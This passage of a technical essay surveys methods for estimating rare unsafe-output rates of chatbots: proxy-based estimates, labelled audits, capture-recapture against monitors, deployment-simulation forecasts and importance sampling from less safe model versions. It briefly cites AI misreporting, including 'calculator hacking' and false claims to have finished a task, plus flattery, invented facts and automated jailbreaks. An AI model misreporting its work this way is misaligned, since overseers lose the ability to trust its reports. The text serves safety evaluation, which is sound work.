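One objection in *Low Probability Estimation*, a personal essay by a former ARC researcher, concerns correlations in the real world. Suppose a model fails on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three together would be 8 in a trillion. If they always occurred together, it would be 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on what people write, so studying the model may not reveal it.

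This objection also applies to an evaluator's proxies. Wu and Hilton's experiment avoided it by drawing input tokens independently, so the shared topics found in real traffic could not have caused QLD's errors.

According to the essay, ARC answers that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself has learned about such correlations. The former researcher considers this a reasonable goal but doubts it would help predict ordinary failures in deployment, because the model probably has no information about how often they will occur. After a year at ARC, the researcher also could not explain exactly what it means for a model to "know" a probability.

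The essay calls the QLD experiment a negative result for ARC's methods. ARC acknowledges that it did not try more advanced sampling methods, which might have made QLD look worse by comparison. A realistic task would also be much harder than predicting one token. The essay's example is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes a long reply ending in a death threat, which it could reach by an enormous number of routes. The former researcher is more hopeful about using rough estimates as a training signal, with simpler tools than ARC has in mind.

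By October 2025, ARC had turned to simpler networks. Hilton reported an algorithm for a one-layer network with random weights and normally distributed inputs. It uses polynomial approximations instead of samples to estimate the probability that all the network's outputs are positive. ARC had proved that the algorithm's accuracy improves with computation at least as fast as that of random sampling. Hilton also said the team was close to an algorithm for the average output of randomly weighted networks with several layers.

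ARC hopes to extend such results through the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that for any quantity random sampling can estimate, some algorithm can do at least as well by reasoning from the structure of the problem. The algorithm may need a hint about that structure, such as the location of a hidden trigger. ARC had no formal definition of this kind of reasoning at the time of the talk, and Hilton said nobody had demonstrated the principle for realistic transformers. Training gives a network a great deal of structure, and an algorithm would have to find that structure before using it.

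Wilson Wu, Lecomte, Hilton and colleagues have since published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). According to Parulekar and Liu, its algorithms can outperform random sampling on networks with several layers, including for some rare events, but the networks still have random weights.

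## Checking the estimate with held-out regions and labelled samples

Wu and Hilton could check their estimates against billions of runs of each model. An evaluator can't do this with a deployed chatbot, but can still try the four-region formula on outputs whose content is already clear and ask a trusted judge to label a sample.

### Closure tests

In a closure test, the evaluator applies the formula to a region whose harmless count they already know, then compares the prediction with that count. The easiest way to create such a region is to move the score threshold. In the running example, 990,000 outputs score too low for A or B. The evaluator can split them at a second, lower threshold and let the middle band play the part of the high one (these counts are also invented):

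| Output score | Prompt feature high | Prompt feature low |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1,830 | 88,200 |
| Low | 17,970 | 882,000 |

The formula predicts 88,200 × 17,970 / 882,000 = 1,797 outputs with a middle score and the prompt feature. The actual count is 1,830, which is 1.8% higher. The sampling error of this comparison is about 2.5%, so chance could explain the mismatch. The test assumes that nearly all of these outputs are harmless. If 50 of them were unsafe, they would raise the count by almost 3%, and the evaluator could mistake this for dependence between the proxies.

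A cautious evaluator includes both the mismatch and its sampling error in the uncertainty of the estimate for A. Combining them gives √(1.8² + 2.5²) = 3.1%, or about 6 of the 200 predicted harmless outputs. This increases the uncertainty of the excess in A from 60 ± 16 to 60 ± 17.

Physicists often find larger mismatches. In one simulation for its *Search for the low-mass isotropic signature of QCD instantons in pp collisions*, ATLAS found an error of up to 20%. ATLAS turned the mismatches from two simulations into adjustable terms in its fit, called nuisance parameters. The fit could then shift the predicted background towards either simulation's pattern of errors, with larger penalties for larger shifts. ATLAS left out the mismatch from a third simulation because that simulation did not match the real data in B, C and D.

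An evaluator could write a similar term as:

harmless outputs in A = (B × C / D) × (1 + 0.2z)

Here z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ATLAS had many bins in A, so it could use the data to find which shifts fitted best. The evaluator has only one count in A and can't learn z from the data, so the error includes the full 20% and the excess becomes 60 ± 43.

ATLAS also tested its background model on real collisions. It grouped the bins of region A by how much signal it expected in them:

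| Expected signal as a share of background | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Adjust the background model |
| 0.2% to 0.4% | Test the adjusted model |
| 0.4% to 4% | Check the model closer to the signal |
| Above 4% | Look for instantons |

In the bins between 0.2% and 0.4%, the largest error was 2.3%, which ATLAS added as a further uncertainty. In the bins between 0.4% and 4%, the counts were consistently above the model's predictions, though mostly within its uncertainty. ATLAS suggests that lower-mass instantons could have added collisions, or that the model could have underestimated the background because these bins were far from the ones used to adjust it.

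The physicists did not look at the data in any bin above 0.4% until they had settled their method. Evaluators should likewise choose their thresholds and closure tests before they count the outputs in A, or they may keep moving the thresholds until a test passes. If they trained the scores to reduce the formula's error, as CMS did in *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation*, they should run the closure tests on outputs they did not use in training.

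### Why agreement near region A is not enough

ATLAS found an error of at most 2.3% in its test bins, but up to 20% in the signal bins of one simulation. The figures are not directly comparable, because the smaller one comes from real data after the model had been adjusted. The difference still matters, because a 2.3% error in the background would be much smaller than the excess, while a 20% error would be larger. One reason the two scores remained dependent was that ATLAS's training had made them less independent at high values than elsewhere.

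The same thing could happen with chatbot replies. Suppose 60 harmless replies in the running example quote the hazard warnings from a chemical's safety data sheet. They all answer prompts that mention a poison, and the classifier gives them all very high scores. Region A then contains 260 harmless outputs, so κ is 1.3. None of these replies has a middle score, so the mismatch in the closure test is still only 1.8%. The evaluator would report 60 unsafe outputs in A when there are none.

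A test region closer to A would be more relevant but would contain fewer outputs. In the running example, 1% of harmless outputs exceed the score threshold. If the evaluator tested the formula on the next 0.5%, only about 100 of those outputs would have the prompt feature. The sampling error would be about 10%, which would be about 20 outputs in A.

Some test regions leave out the cases that matter. CMS checked one background estimate on collisions with low-momentum muons (heavier relatives of electrons), but its definition of the test region left two bins in the comparison empty. In another test, CMS took collisions that had failed one of its two main conditions and divided them using a different muon measurement. An evaluator could similarly take prompts that don't mention a poison and divide them by whether they mention a weapon. A good result would be encouraging, but replies about weapons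 and replies about poisons could produce false alarms for different reasons.

### Labelling a sample from each region

Labels provide a more direct check. In a stratified audit, the evaluator draws a random sample from each region and a judge labels it. If a region contains N outputs and the judge finds u unsafe ones among n labelled, the estimated total over all regions is:

unsafe outputs = Σ N × u / n

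Suppose the judge labels every output in A and a sample from each of the other regions:

| Region | Outputs | Labelled | Found unsafe | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 260 | 260 | 58 | 58 |
| B | 9,800 | 1,000 | 2 | 19.6 |
| C | 19,800 | 1,000 | 1 | 19.8 |
| D | 970,200 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1,000,060 | 7,260 | 61 | 97.4 |

The 58 unsafe outputs in A agree well with the four-region estimate of 60 ± 16. The other 202 outputs are harmless, compared with a prediction of 200, so κ is 1.01 with a standard error of about 0.07. The samples from B and C suggest low contamination of about 0.2% and 0.1%, which would raise the prediction for A by only 0.6.

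Once a judge has read all of A, the evaluator can count the unsafe outputs there without the formula. The measured κ could still be useful for later traffic, or for traffic that privacy rules prevent anyone from reading, if the dependence stays the same.

The total is much less certain than the count in A. With p = u/n, the usual formula for its variance is:

variance = Σ N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

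This gives a standard error of 23 and a 95% interval from 52 to 143. The total can't be as low as 52, because the judge has already found 61 unsafe outputs. The upper end is also too low, because D's sample contained no unsafe outputs, so D adds nothing to the variance even though it is by far the largest region. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* that intervals of this type often perform poorly when proportions are close to 0 or 1.

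By the rule of three, D could still contain up to about 580 unsafe outputs after 5,000 clean labels. To lower that bound to 60, the judge would have to label about 48,500 outputs from D and find none unsafe. An upper limit for the total also has to allow for sampling error in B and C. If the evaluator divides the 5% risk of error equally among the three sampled regions, their upper limits are 76 for B, 120 for C and 794 for D. Adding the 58 in A gives a cautious upper limit of about 1,050, which allows for unsafe outputs in D that the sample missed.

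Uncertainty about how many unsafe outputs D contains also affects s, the share of unsafe outputs that fall in A. The point estimates give an s of 60%, but s would be about 9% if D contained 580 unsafe outputs.

If the true rate were 97 unsafe outputs per million, a simple random sample of 7,260 outputs would have about a 50% chance of containing none. But a sample of that size with no unsafe outputs would give an upper bound of 413 per million, which is lower than the stratified audit's. The labels in A are good for showing that harm exists, but a low upper bound requires many labels in D.

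The variance is smallest when the evaluator samples each region in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of outputs in the region and p is the fraction that are unsafe. If D contained 60 unsafe outputs, and B and C had the rates found in the audit, about 88% of the labels outside A should go to D, compared with 71% in the example. But the evaluator has to guess these rates before the audit, and the rate in D is the hardest to guess.

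Some analysts avoid estimates of exactly zero by adding half an event. Williams and colleagues use this method, called Jeffreys smoothing, for categories of misbehaviour with no observed cases:

smoothed rate = (u + ½) / (n + 1)

For D, this gives 97 unsafe outputs. Smoothing all three sampled regions raises the total from 97 to 209, although the judge has found no additional unsafe outputs. With 10,000 clean labels instead of 5,000, the smoothed estimate for D would be about half as large, so it mainly reflects the sample size.

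### A random audit as the second detector

An evaluator can also use a random audit to estimate how many unsafe outputs a detector missed. Capture-recapture estimates this number using two detectors, but they must be independent among unsafe outputs. According to *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada*, analysts can't test for independence with only two data sources.

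Random sampling makes the assumption true by design. Suppose a monitor flags some outputs and reviewers confirm that 100 of the flagged outputs are unsafe. The evaluator also draws 1% of all outputs at random for a judge to label. Every unsafe output has the same 1% chance of entering the audit, whether or not the monitor caught it. If the monitor missed 200, the expected counts are:

| Unsafe outputs | In the audit | Not in the audit |
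|---|---|---|
| Caught by the monitor | 1 | 99 |
| Missed by the monitor | 2 | 198 |

The dependence factor is 1 × 198 / (99 × 2) = 1. Epidemiologists call the random sample an anchor stream. In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025), the estimators that use an anchor stream need no assumptions about how the other source selects its cases, so the method would still work if the monitor caught only the crudest threats.

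Let ψ be the share of outputs in the audit. The estimator in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) is:

total = caught by both + caught by the monitor only + caught by the audit only / ψ

In the example, this is 1 + 99 + 2/0.01 = 300. The 2 unsafe outputs that only the audit found represent about 200 that the monitor missed.

The Lincoln-Petersen formula also gives 300 here, but that result depends on the single output that both the monitor and the audit found. If they had found two in common, the estimate would have been 200. They also had a 37% chance of finding none in common, in which case the formula would divide by zero. The anchor-stream estimator avoids these problems because the evaluator knows ψ exactly.

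This is a stratified audit with two groups: reviewers check every flagged output, and the judge labels 1% of the rest. It has the same weakness when the counts are small. A count of 2 has a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the monitor could have missed from 24 to 720 unsafe outputs.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out the conditions for an anchor stream in disease testing. Organisers tell people they have been randomly selected only after voluntary testing has closed for the day, so that selection can't affect who volunteers. They record both positive and negative results, and link the records from voluntary and random testing. Almost everyone selected must be reachable and willing to take part, and the test must make no errors.

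For chatbot outputs, the evaluator can draw the sample after the monitor has finished and hide the monitor's flags from the judge. Getting access to every output is harder. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded Temporary Chats. If people who want harmful instructions are more likely to opt out or use Temporary Chats, a random sample of the remaining traffic will underestimate the overall rate.

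### Mistakes by the judge

Ge and colleagues relax the requirement for a perfect test by correcting each test's results with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which uses known detection and false-alarm rates. In one set of simulations, 100 of 1,000 people were infected, and people with symptoms were much more likely to volunteer for testing. A random sample of 50 people gave an estimate of the number infected with a standard deviation of 54. Adding the volunteers' results reduced the standard deviation to 45.

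Infection in these simulations was about a thousand times as common as unsafe outputs in the audit example, and false positives distort an estimate far more when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose the judge wrongly labels one harmless output in 1,000 as unsafe. In region A, this adds an average of 0.2 to the count of 58. In the sample from D, it produces about 5 false positives, and because each represents 194 outputs, the estimated total rises by about 970. A single false positive in D would triple the estimate, from 97 to 291.

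The correction needs a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. In a worked example, Ge and colleagues assumed that a laboratory test never gave false positives, because it had given none in 100 uninfected samples. With 100 samples, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A judge with that rate would wrongly flag 30,000 of every million harmless outputs.

The correction can also produce a negative rate, which Ge and colleagues replace with zero. This raises the average estimate, because no other estimates are lowered to compensate. In their simulations with the least accurate tests, estimates from random samples of 50 people averaged 104 infections instead of 100. The bias would be much worse for a rare harm, where random error could easily be larger than the true rate.

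A better remedy is to have other reviewers check every output that the judge labels unsafe. In the example, they would check about 68 outputs, including 7 false positives, so the extra work is small. But the reviewers need to avoid repeating the judge's mistakes.

Missed harm is less damaging to the estimate but harder to find. If the judge recognises 80% of unsafe outputs, an estimate of 97 should be about 122, and the upper bound for D rises from 580 to about 730. To measure the miss rate, reviewers would have to reread some of the 7,200 outputs that the judge labelled harmless, and they would probably find very few mistakes. Testing the judge on known examples of harmful replies would take less work, but these may be easier to recognise than the ones in real traffic. If the judge never recognises a particular kind of harm, a larger audit won't reveal it.

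### Forecasts checked after release

An evaluator can also make a forecast and check it later. Williams and colleagues did this for new OpenAI models using deployment simulation, which does not use the four-region formula. They took real conversations with an existing model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. A GPT-5 grader labelled the replacements, and the share with each type of misbehaviour was the forecast. After release, the same grader labelled the new model's replies in real conversations.

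The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, dated August 2025 to March 2026. It covered 20 categories, including hateful content, encouragement of self-harm and false claims to have finished a task. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April, so the results could not have influenced either set of forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

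OpenAI reports that these forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of about 7 or 15. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the existing test did so in 7. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and the existing test in 16.

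For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score on the registered measure was slightly worse. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Evaluators testing a new method should include a simple baseline like this, since a forecast can be close to the truth just because little has changed.

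The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own deployment. This was a kind of closure test, because they already knew the real rates. Users' prompts had not changed, so any mismatch had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors appeared in this test too. Without the simulation's errors, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software used for the simulation and for real traffic, which they have since fixed.

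These comparisons do not test the grader, because it labelled both the simulated and the real replies. For hateful content, the forecast was 25.1 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 39.0, or 1.6 times the forecast. If 10 per 100,000 in each figure were false alarms, the correct figures would be 15.1 and 29.0, and the real rate would be 1.9 times the forecast. Shared false alarms can make a forecast look more accurate than it is.

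An evaluator could test the four-region estimate similarly, by registering a prediction for next month's harmless count in A and having a judge label that region when the month ends. The proxies' behaviour might change in the meantime. Williams and colleagues found that, in the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. A κ measured on old traffic could become outdated just as quickly.

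Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would behave better.

Like any random sample, the simulation will usually miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to cause failures, then correcting the estimate for the resulting bias.

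## Rare-event sampling as a reference value

Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton also applied to prompts. The estimate uses no proxies, so an evaluator can use it to check an estimate that assumes the proxies are independent. More recent methods keep the prompt fixed, draw replies from a less safe version of the model, and reweight them to estimate the original model's rate of unsafe replies.

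### Reweighting replies from a less safe model

Let P(y) be the probability that the target model gives reply y to a fixed prompt, and let Q(y) be the probability that a less safe version gives the same reply. C(y) is 1 if the reply is unsafe and 0 if it is harmless. The target's unsafe-output rate on this prompt is:

r = Σ P(y) × C(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

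r = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × C(y)

The sum is now an average over replies from the less safe version. The evaluator can estimate it by drawing n replies from that version:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) × C(yᵢ), where w(y) = P(y) / Q(y)

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so an evaluator with access to both models can calculate every weight w exactly. Over many repetitions the estimate averages out to r, as long as the less safe version has some chance of writing every unsafe reply the target can write.

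In this invented example, the target model refuses a request 99.99% of the time. Otherwise it gives harmful instructions, either bluntly or as a story. Two less safe versions of the model are available, and each complies half the time.

| Reply | Target | Version 1 | Weight | Version 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| Blunt instructions | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 49.99% | 0.00004 |
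| Instructions in a story | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.01% | 0.8 |

The true rate is 100 per million. A thousand replies from version 1 contain about 500 unsafe ones, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 100 per million. Its relative standard error is about 3%. Direct sampling from the target would need ten million replies to reach the same error.

The weights do not correct for a judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly labels one refusal as unsafe, that refusal's weight of 2 adds 2,000 per million to the estimate, 20 times the true rate. Truly unsafe replies have tiny weights, so reviewers who can't recheck everything should start with the flagged replies that have the largest weights.

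### When a few weights dominate

Version 2 complies as often as version 1 but almost never tells a story, which is how the target usually gives harmful instructions. A thousand replies from version 2 have a 90% chance of containing no story, in which case the estimate is about 20 per million, five times too low. If one story appears, its weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to 820 per million, eight times too high. The average over many runs is still correct, but hardly any single run gives an estimate close to the true rate.

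Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the error into two parts:

relative variance = (1/n) × [(1 − r_Q)/r_Q + χ²/r_Q]

Here r_Q is the share of the less safe version's replies that are unsafe. The first term is large if failures are still rare in that version. The second depends on χ², which measures how much the mix of unsafe replies differs between the two models and is zero if the mixes match. The relative variance is 1/n for version 1, about 6,400/n for version 2, and about 10,000/n for direct sampling, so version 2 saves only about a third of the samples direct sampling needs.

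Long replies make the problem worse, because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the target is 5% more likely than the less safe version to produce each token in a 200-token reply, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

The evaluator may not notice that anything is wrong. A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which falls when a few weights dominate. But in the version 2 runs without a story, every unsafe reply has the same weight, so the check reveals no problem and the calculated error is only 3%. Yang and colleagues warn that weights from a finite sample can't show whether the sample missed an important kind of failure.

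### Five models compared with brute force

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes tests of this approach on five open models. The researchers used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They first sampled 10,000 replies to each request and had a small trained judge score them. For comparison, they also generated one reply by always choosing the most likely next token, as many safety evaluations do.

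| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest reply | Requests with any harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They then drew 1,000 replies per request from a less safe version of each model and reweighted them. To control the weights, they could have the less safe version write only the start of a reply and the target model finish it. The two models' probabilities cancel for every token the target writes, so only the start affects the weight. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that best reproduced the target's own unsafe replies.

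Most of the reweighted estimates were close to the brute-force rates, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for two failures on ordinary questions, flattery and invented facts, although the researchers tested only 20 questions for each. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

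The comparison left out every request for which brute force found no harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, that removed 82% of the requests, including those with the rarest failures. The exclusion also biases the reference rate upward for some of the remaining requests. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply in 10,000 attempts. If it does, its brute-force rate is at least one in 10,000, or ten times the true rate. As with OpenAI's forecasts, the comparison doesn't test the judge, because the same judge labelled both sets of replies.

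### From one prompt to real traffic

These rates apply to single prompts, and small changes in wording can change them greatly. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from zero to 14% in the most harmful rewrite. For Phi-4 it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. A rate of 5 in a trillion is far too low to check with 10,000 direct samples, but the researchers confirmed by direct sampling that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harm more often.

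An evaluator who wants the rate of unsafe replies across all traffic has to sample prompts as well as replies, and importance sampling of replies doesn't reduce the error from the choice of prompts. A few prompts are enough if every prompt has the same small chance of producing an unsafe reply. But if one prompt in a million always produces an unsafe reply and the rest never do, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of containing no unsafe prompts, however many replies the evaluator draws.

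The evaluator also needs the model's weights, or at least a less safe version of the model and the token probabilities from both. Companies have this access to their own models, but outside evaluators usually have it only for open models.

### Extrapolating the failure rate

Another approach varies the model gradually from a less safe one to the target. The evaluator measures the failure rate at points where failures are common, then extrapolates the trend to the target. Logit-path extrapolation, introduced in May 2026, does this by blending the two models' next-token logits. Its main assumption is that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with the blend weight once the rate is below about 50%.

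The first test used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that rarely refuses. The task was to sort harmful requests into those that Qwen would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it wouldn't. The extrapolation sorted them as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many replies, and better than importance sampling from the version that rarely refuses. A good sorting score doesn't require accurate rates, because an estimator that made every rate ten times too high would put the requests in the same order.

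The straight line is an observed pattern that the mathematics doesn't guarantee. In the example with two ways of giving instructions, a line fitted to settings where blunt replies dominate could extrapolate towards 20 per million instead of 100, because story replies matter only near the target.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives a way to get the slope from a single setting. The paper studnied Qwen3-8B before and after it was trained to write more secure code. In one task, the model had to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through the comparison's timing, and it failed if it used an ordinary equality test.

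Their dial, α, is −1 for the more secure model and 0 for the earlier one, and higher values make failures more common. If P(α) is the failure rate and p_α(y) is the probability of reply y at that setting, then:

slope of log P(α) = average of [d log p_α(y) / dα] over the failures

The right-hand side is how quickly each failing reply becomes more likely as the dial turns. The evaluator can calculate it from the token probabilities of the failures already sampled, without measuring the rate at a second setting. The estimate at another setting β is then:

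P(β) = P(α) × e^(slope × (β − α))

In the token task, 124 of 1,024 replies failed at α = 4.5, a rate of 12.1%. If the slope there were 1.6, extrapolating 5.5 units to the more secure model would give an estimate of 12.1% × e^(−8.8), or about 18 per million. Over that distance, a 10% steeper slope would lower the estimate by a factor of 2.4.

The starting point must be high enough to produce failures but low enough that the failure rate hasn't begun to level off. ALE sets it by using unlabelled replies to measure how far the model's output has moved from the earlier checkpoint's. Only the final batch of 1,024 replies needs labels.

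For 37 of 41 failure rates, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. On short expressions, the typical error was a factor of 1.36. Importance sampling had a typical error of a factor of 1.19, but it needed about four times as many labels because it used some of them to choose where to sample.

The results were less consistent for longer pieces of code, which could fail in several ways. The table shows five of the 12 rates. Coverage is the share of directly observed failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified sample's failures. Both estimates use the amplified sample, and a ratio of 1 means the estimate is perfect.

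| Coverage | Direct rate per 100,000 | Extrapolation ÷ direct rate | Importance sampling ÷ direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 10 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 19 | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, with a 95% interval of 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct rate. In the second row, it gave a rate 11 times too high because a rare failure appeared once and dominated the estimate. Extrapolation was more accurate than importance sampling in both rows but less accurate where coverage was high. An evaluator wouldn't know the coverage without the direct count, so Reichherzer and colleagues calculate both estimates and use importance sampling as a check. A large gap between the two estimates signals a problem, but both can be far too low, as in the third row.

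The tests covered one model and a small set of coding tasks. A program could check whether each reply had failed, so an unreliable judge was not a problem. Low coverage is likely to be a bigger problem for harmful advice, which can take many more forms than a faulty comparison.

### One-in-a-billion events in small models

Yang and colleagues studied rarer events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Their method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often while penalising large departures from the original. It then uses the copy for importance sampling. They tested it on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion.

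Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token within the next 10 to 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues chose these events because their reference rates can be calculated accurately even if the event never occurs in the sampled replies. At each position in an ordinary reply, the model assigns a probability to the target token. Summing these probabilities over the positions up to the token's first appearance, then averaging the sums over many replies, gives the event's probability. No similar shortcut exists for harm, which depends on the meaning of the whole reply.

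For ten events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the trained copy of GPT-2 needed about 1,100 replies of 50 tokens to estimate the true probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million replies. Training each copy took another 38,400 replies. Including training, the method used about 950 times less computation than direct sampling.

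The reduction in computation was much smaller for combinations. For an event that required three particular words in any order and occurred about four times in a million, the method used one-eleventh as much computation as direct sampling. For a more common combination, which occurred 0.66% of the time, training made the method use about 146 times as much computation as direct sampling.

To estimate rates of harm with this method, an evaluator would need a training signal that rises as a reply gets closer to being unsafe. Yang and colleagues suggest using a step that the failure requires. If the failure is an agent destroying important data, for example, the step could be issuing a delete command. The signal can include harmless cases because the final estimate gives them zero weight. But if it leaves out one way of causing the harm, the copy may rarely produce that failure, and the estimate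 will probably be too low.

### Climbing a ladder of scores

Subset simulation reaches a rare event in steps, as Parulekar and Liu's splitting method does, but works on outputs ranked by a harm score. If S is that score and t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_L are rising thresholds, the method estimates:

Pr(S > t₁) × Pr(S > t₂, given S > t₁) × … × Pr(unsafe, given S > t_L)

The evaluator sets each threshold so that about 10% of outputs pass, then refills the sample with random variations of the ones that passed. After four steps, the sample represents the top one in 10,000 outputs. If 6% of those are unsafe, the estimate is 0.0001 × 0.06, or 6 per million.

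For a probability of one in 100,000, five steps of 20,000 outputs take 100,000 outputs in total, while direct sampling needs about ten million for a 10% relative error. This saving requires a score that ranks outputs roughly by how likely they are to be unsafe. The product above counts only unsafe outputs that also score above the last threshold. If 40% of unsafe outputs are polite and score below that threshold, the true rate in the example is 10 per million instead of 6, and more sampling won't correct the estimate. If the score is unrelated to harm, unsafe outputs will be no more common in the final sample than in ordinary traffic.

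Random changes can also miss some kinds of failure. Yang and colleagues tested a related method that edits whole replies at random and favours those with higher scores. It estimated moderately common events well but found none rarer than about one in 100,000, even with more computation than their own method used.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn the score from labelled examples instead of designing it by hand. They first tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits, measuring how often small changes to an image altered the classifier's answer. Direct sampling gave an average rate of 0.403%. Estimates using their five best scores ranged from 0.402% to 0.403%, while a conventional version of subset simulation gave 0.96%.

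The language-model test used 40,320 records of an automated attacker trying to jailbreak Llama-3.1-8B over 20 turns. The score came from the internal state of the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, so the method didn't need access to the target model's weights. One score that had worked well on digits had an average error of 56.6%, and a different score reduced this to 2.6%. These errors were measured against reference rates that were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so even the better estimates could be more than 2.6% from the true rates.

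The attacker succeeded 5 to 25% of the time, so jailbreaks were not rare in the data. Wang and colleagues multiplied this success rate by an assumed share of hostile users. If one user in 1,000 is hostile, this gives 50 to 250 jailbreaks per million. An error in the assumed share would carry over directly to the estimate.

The high-scoring region also didn't match the jailbreaks exactly, so they applied a correction:

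jailbreak rate = share above the threshold × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring outputs that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. Recall plays the same role as s, the share of unsafe outputs that fall in region A, and estimating it requires labelled jailbreaks from both sides of the threshold. When Wang and colleagues applied the same correction to a different style of attack, the error was about 42%. Measuring precision and recall again for that style reduced the error to 2.9%.

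SCARCE's mathematical guarantee limits only overestimates. If the estimated share passing each step is not too high on average, there is at least a 95% chance that the result is no more than 20 times the true probability of reaching the high-scoring region. An estimate of 10 per million would therefore imply a true value of at least 0.5 per million. The guarantee puts no upper limit on the true value, so it can't show that a model is safe.

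### Testing an estimate from two proxies

If an evaluator can read every output in region A, labeling them is a simpler check than any of these methods. Rare-event sampling is more useful when there is nothing to label, as in the earlier example of very detailed toxin instructions for a user with a grudge.

The evaluator can test independence directly by taking a random sample of prompts that mention a grudge and estimating how often the replies would be extremely detailed. If the two proxies are independent, this rate should match the 20 per million found in all traffic. A rate of 110 per million would mean that the two-proxy estimate was 5.5 times too low. A score defines the event here, so a judge's false alarms can't affect the result.

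Direct sampling would need about five million replies to estimate a rate of 20 per million with a 10% error. If importance sampling saved as much as it did on StrongREJECT, 250,000 to 500,000 replies would be enough. Spreading them over thousands of prompts would be better than drawing many replies to a few, because the rate can vary so much between prompts.

| Method | Access needed | Sample cost | Main assumption | Fit to real traffic |
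|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-region estimate | Outputs and two proxies; no model weights | A million outputs in the running example, with few labels | The proxies are independent among harmless outputs, and B, C and D contain little harm | Uses traffic directly, but topics can make the proxies dependent |
| Importance sampling from a less safe version | Model weights | 1,000 replies per prompt in the StrongREJECT test | The less safe version writes all the main kinds of unsafe reply | One prompt at a time, so prompts need sampling too |
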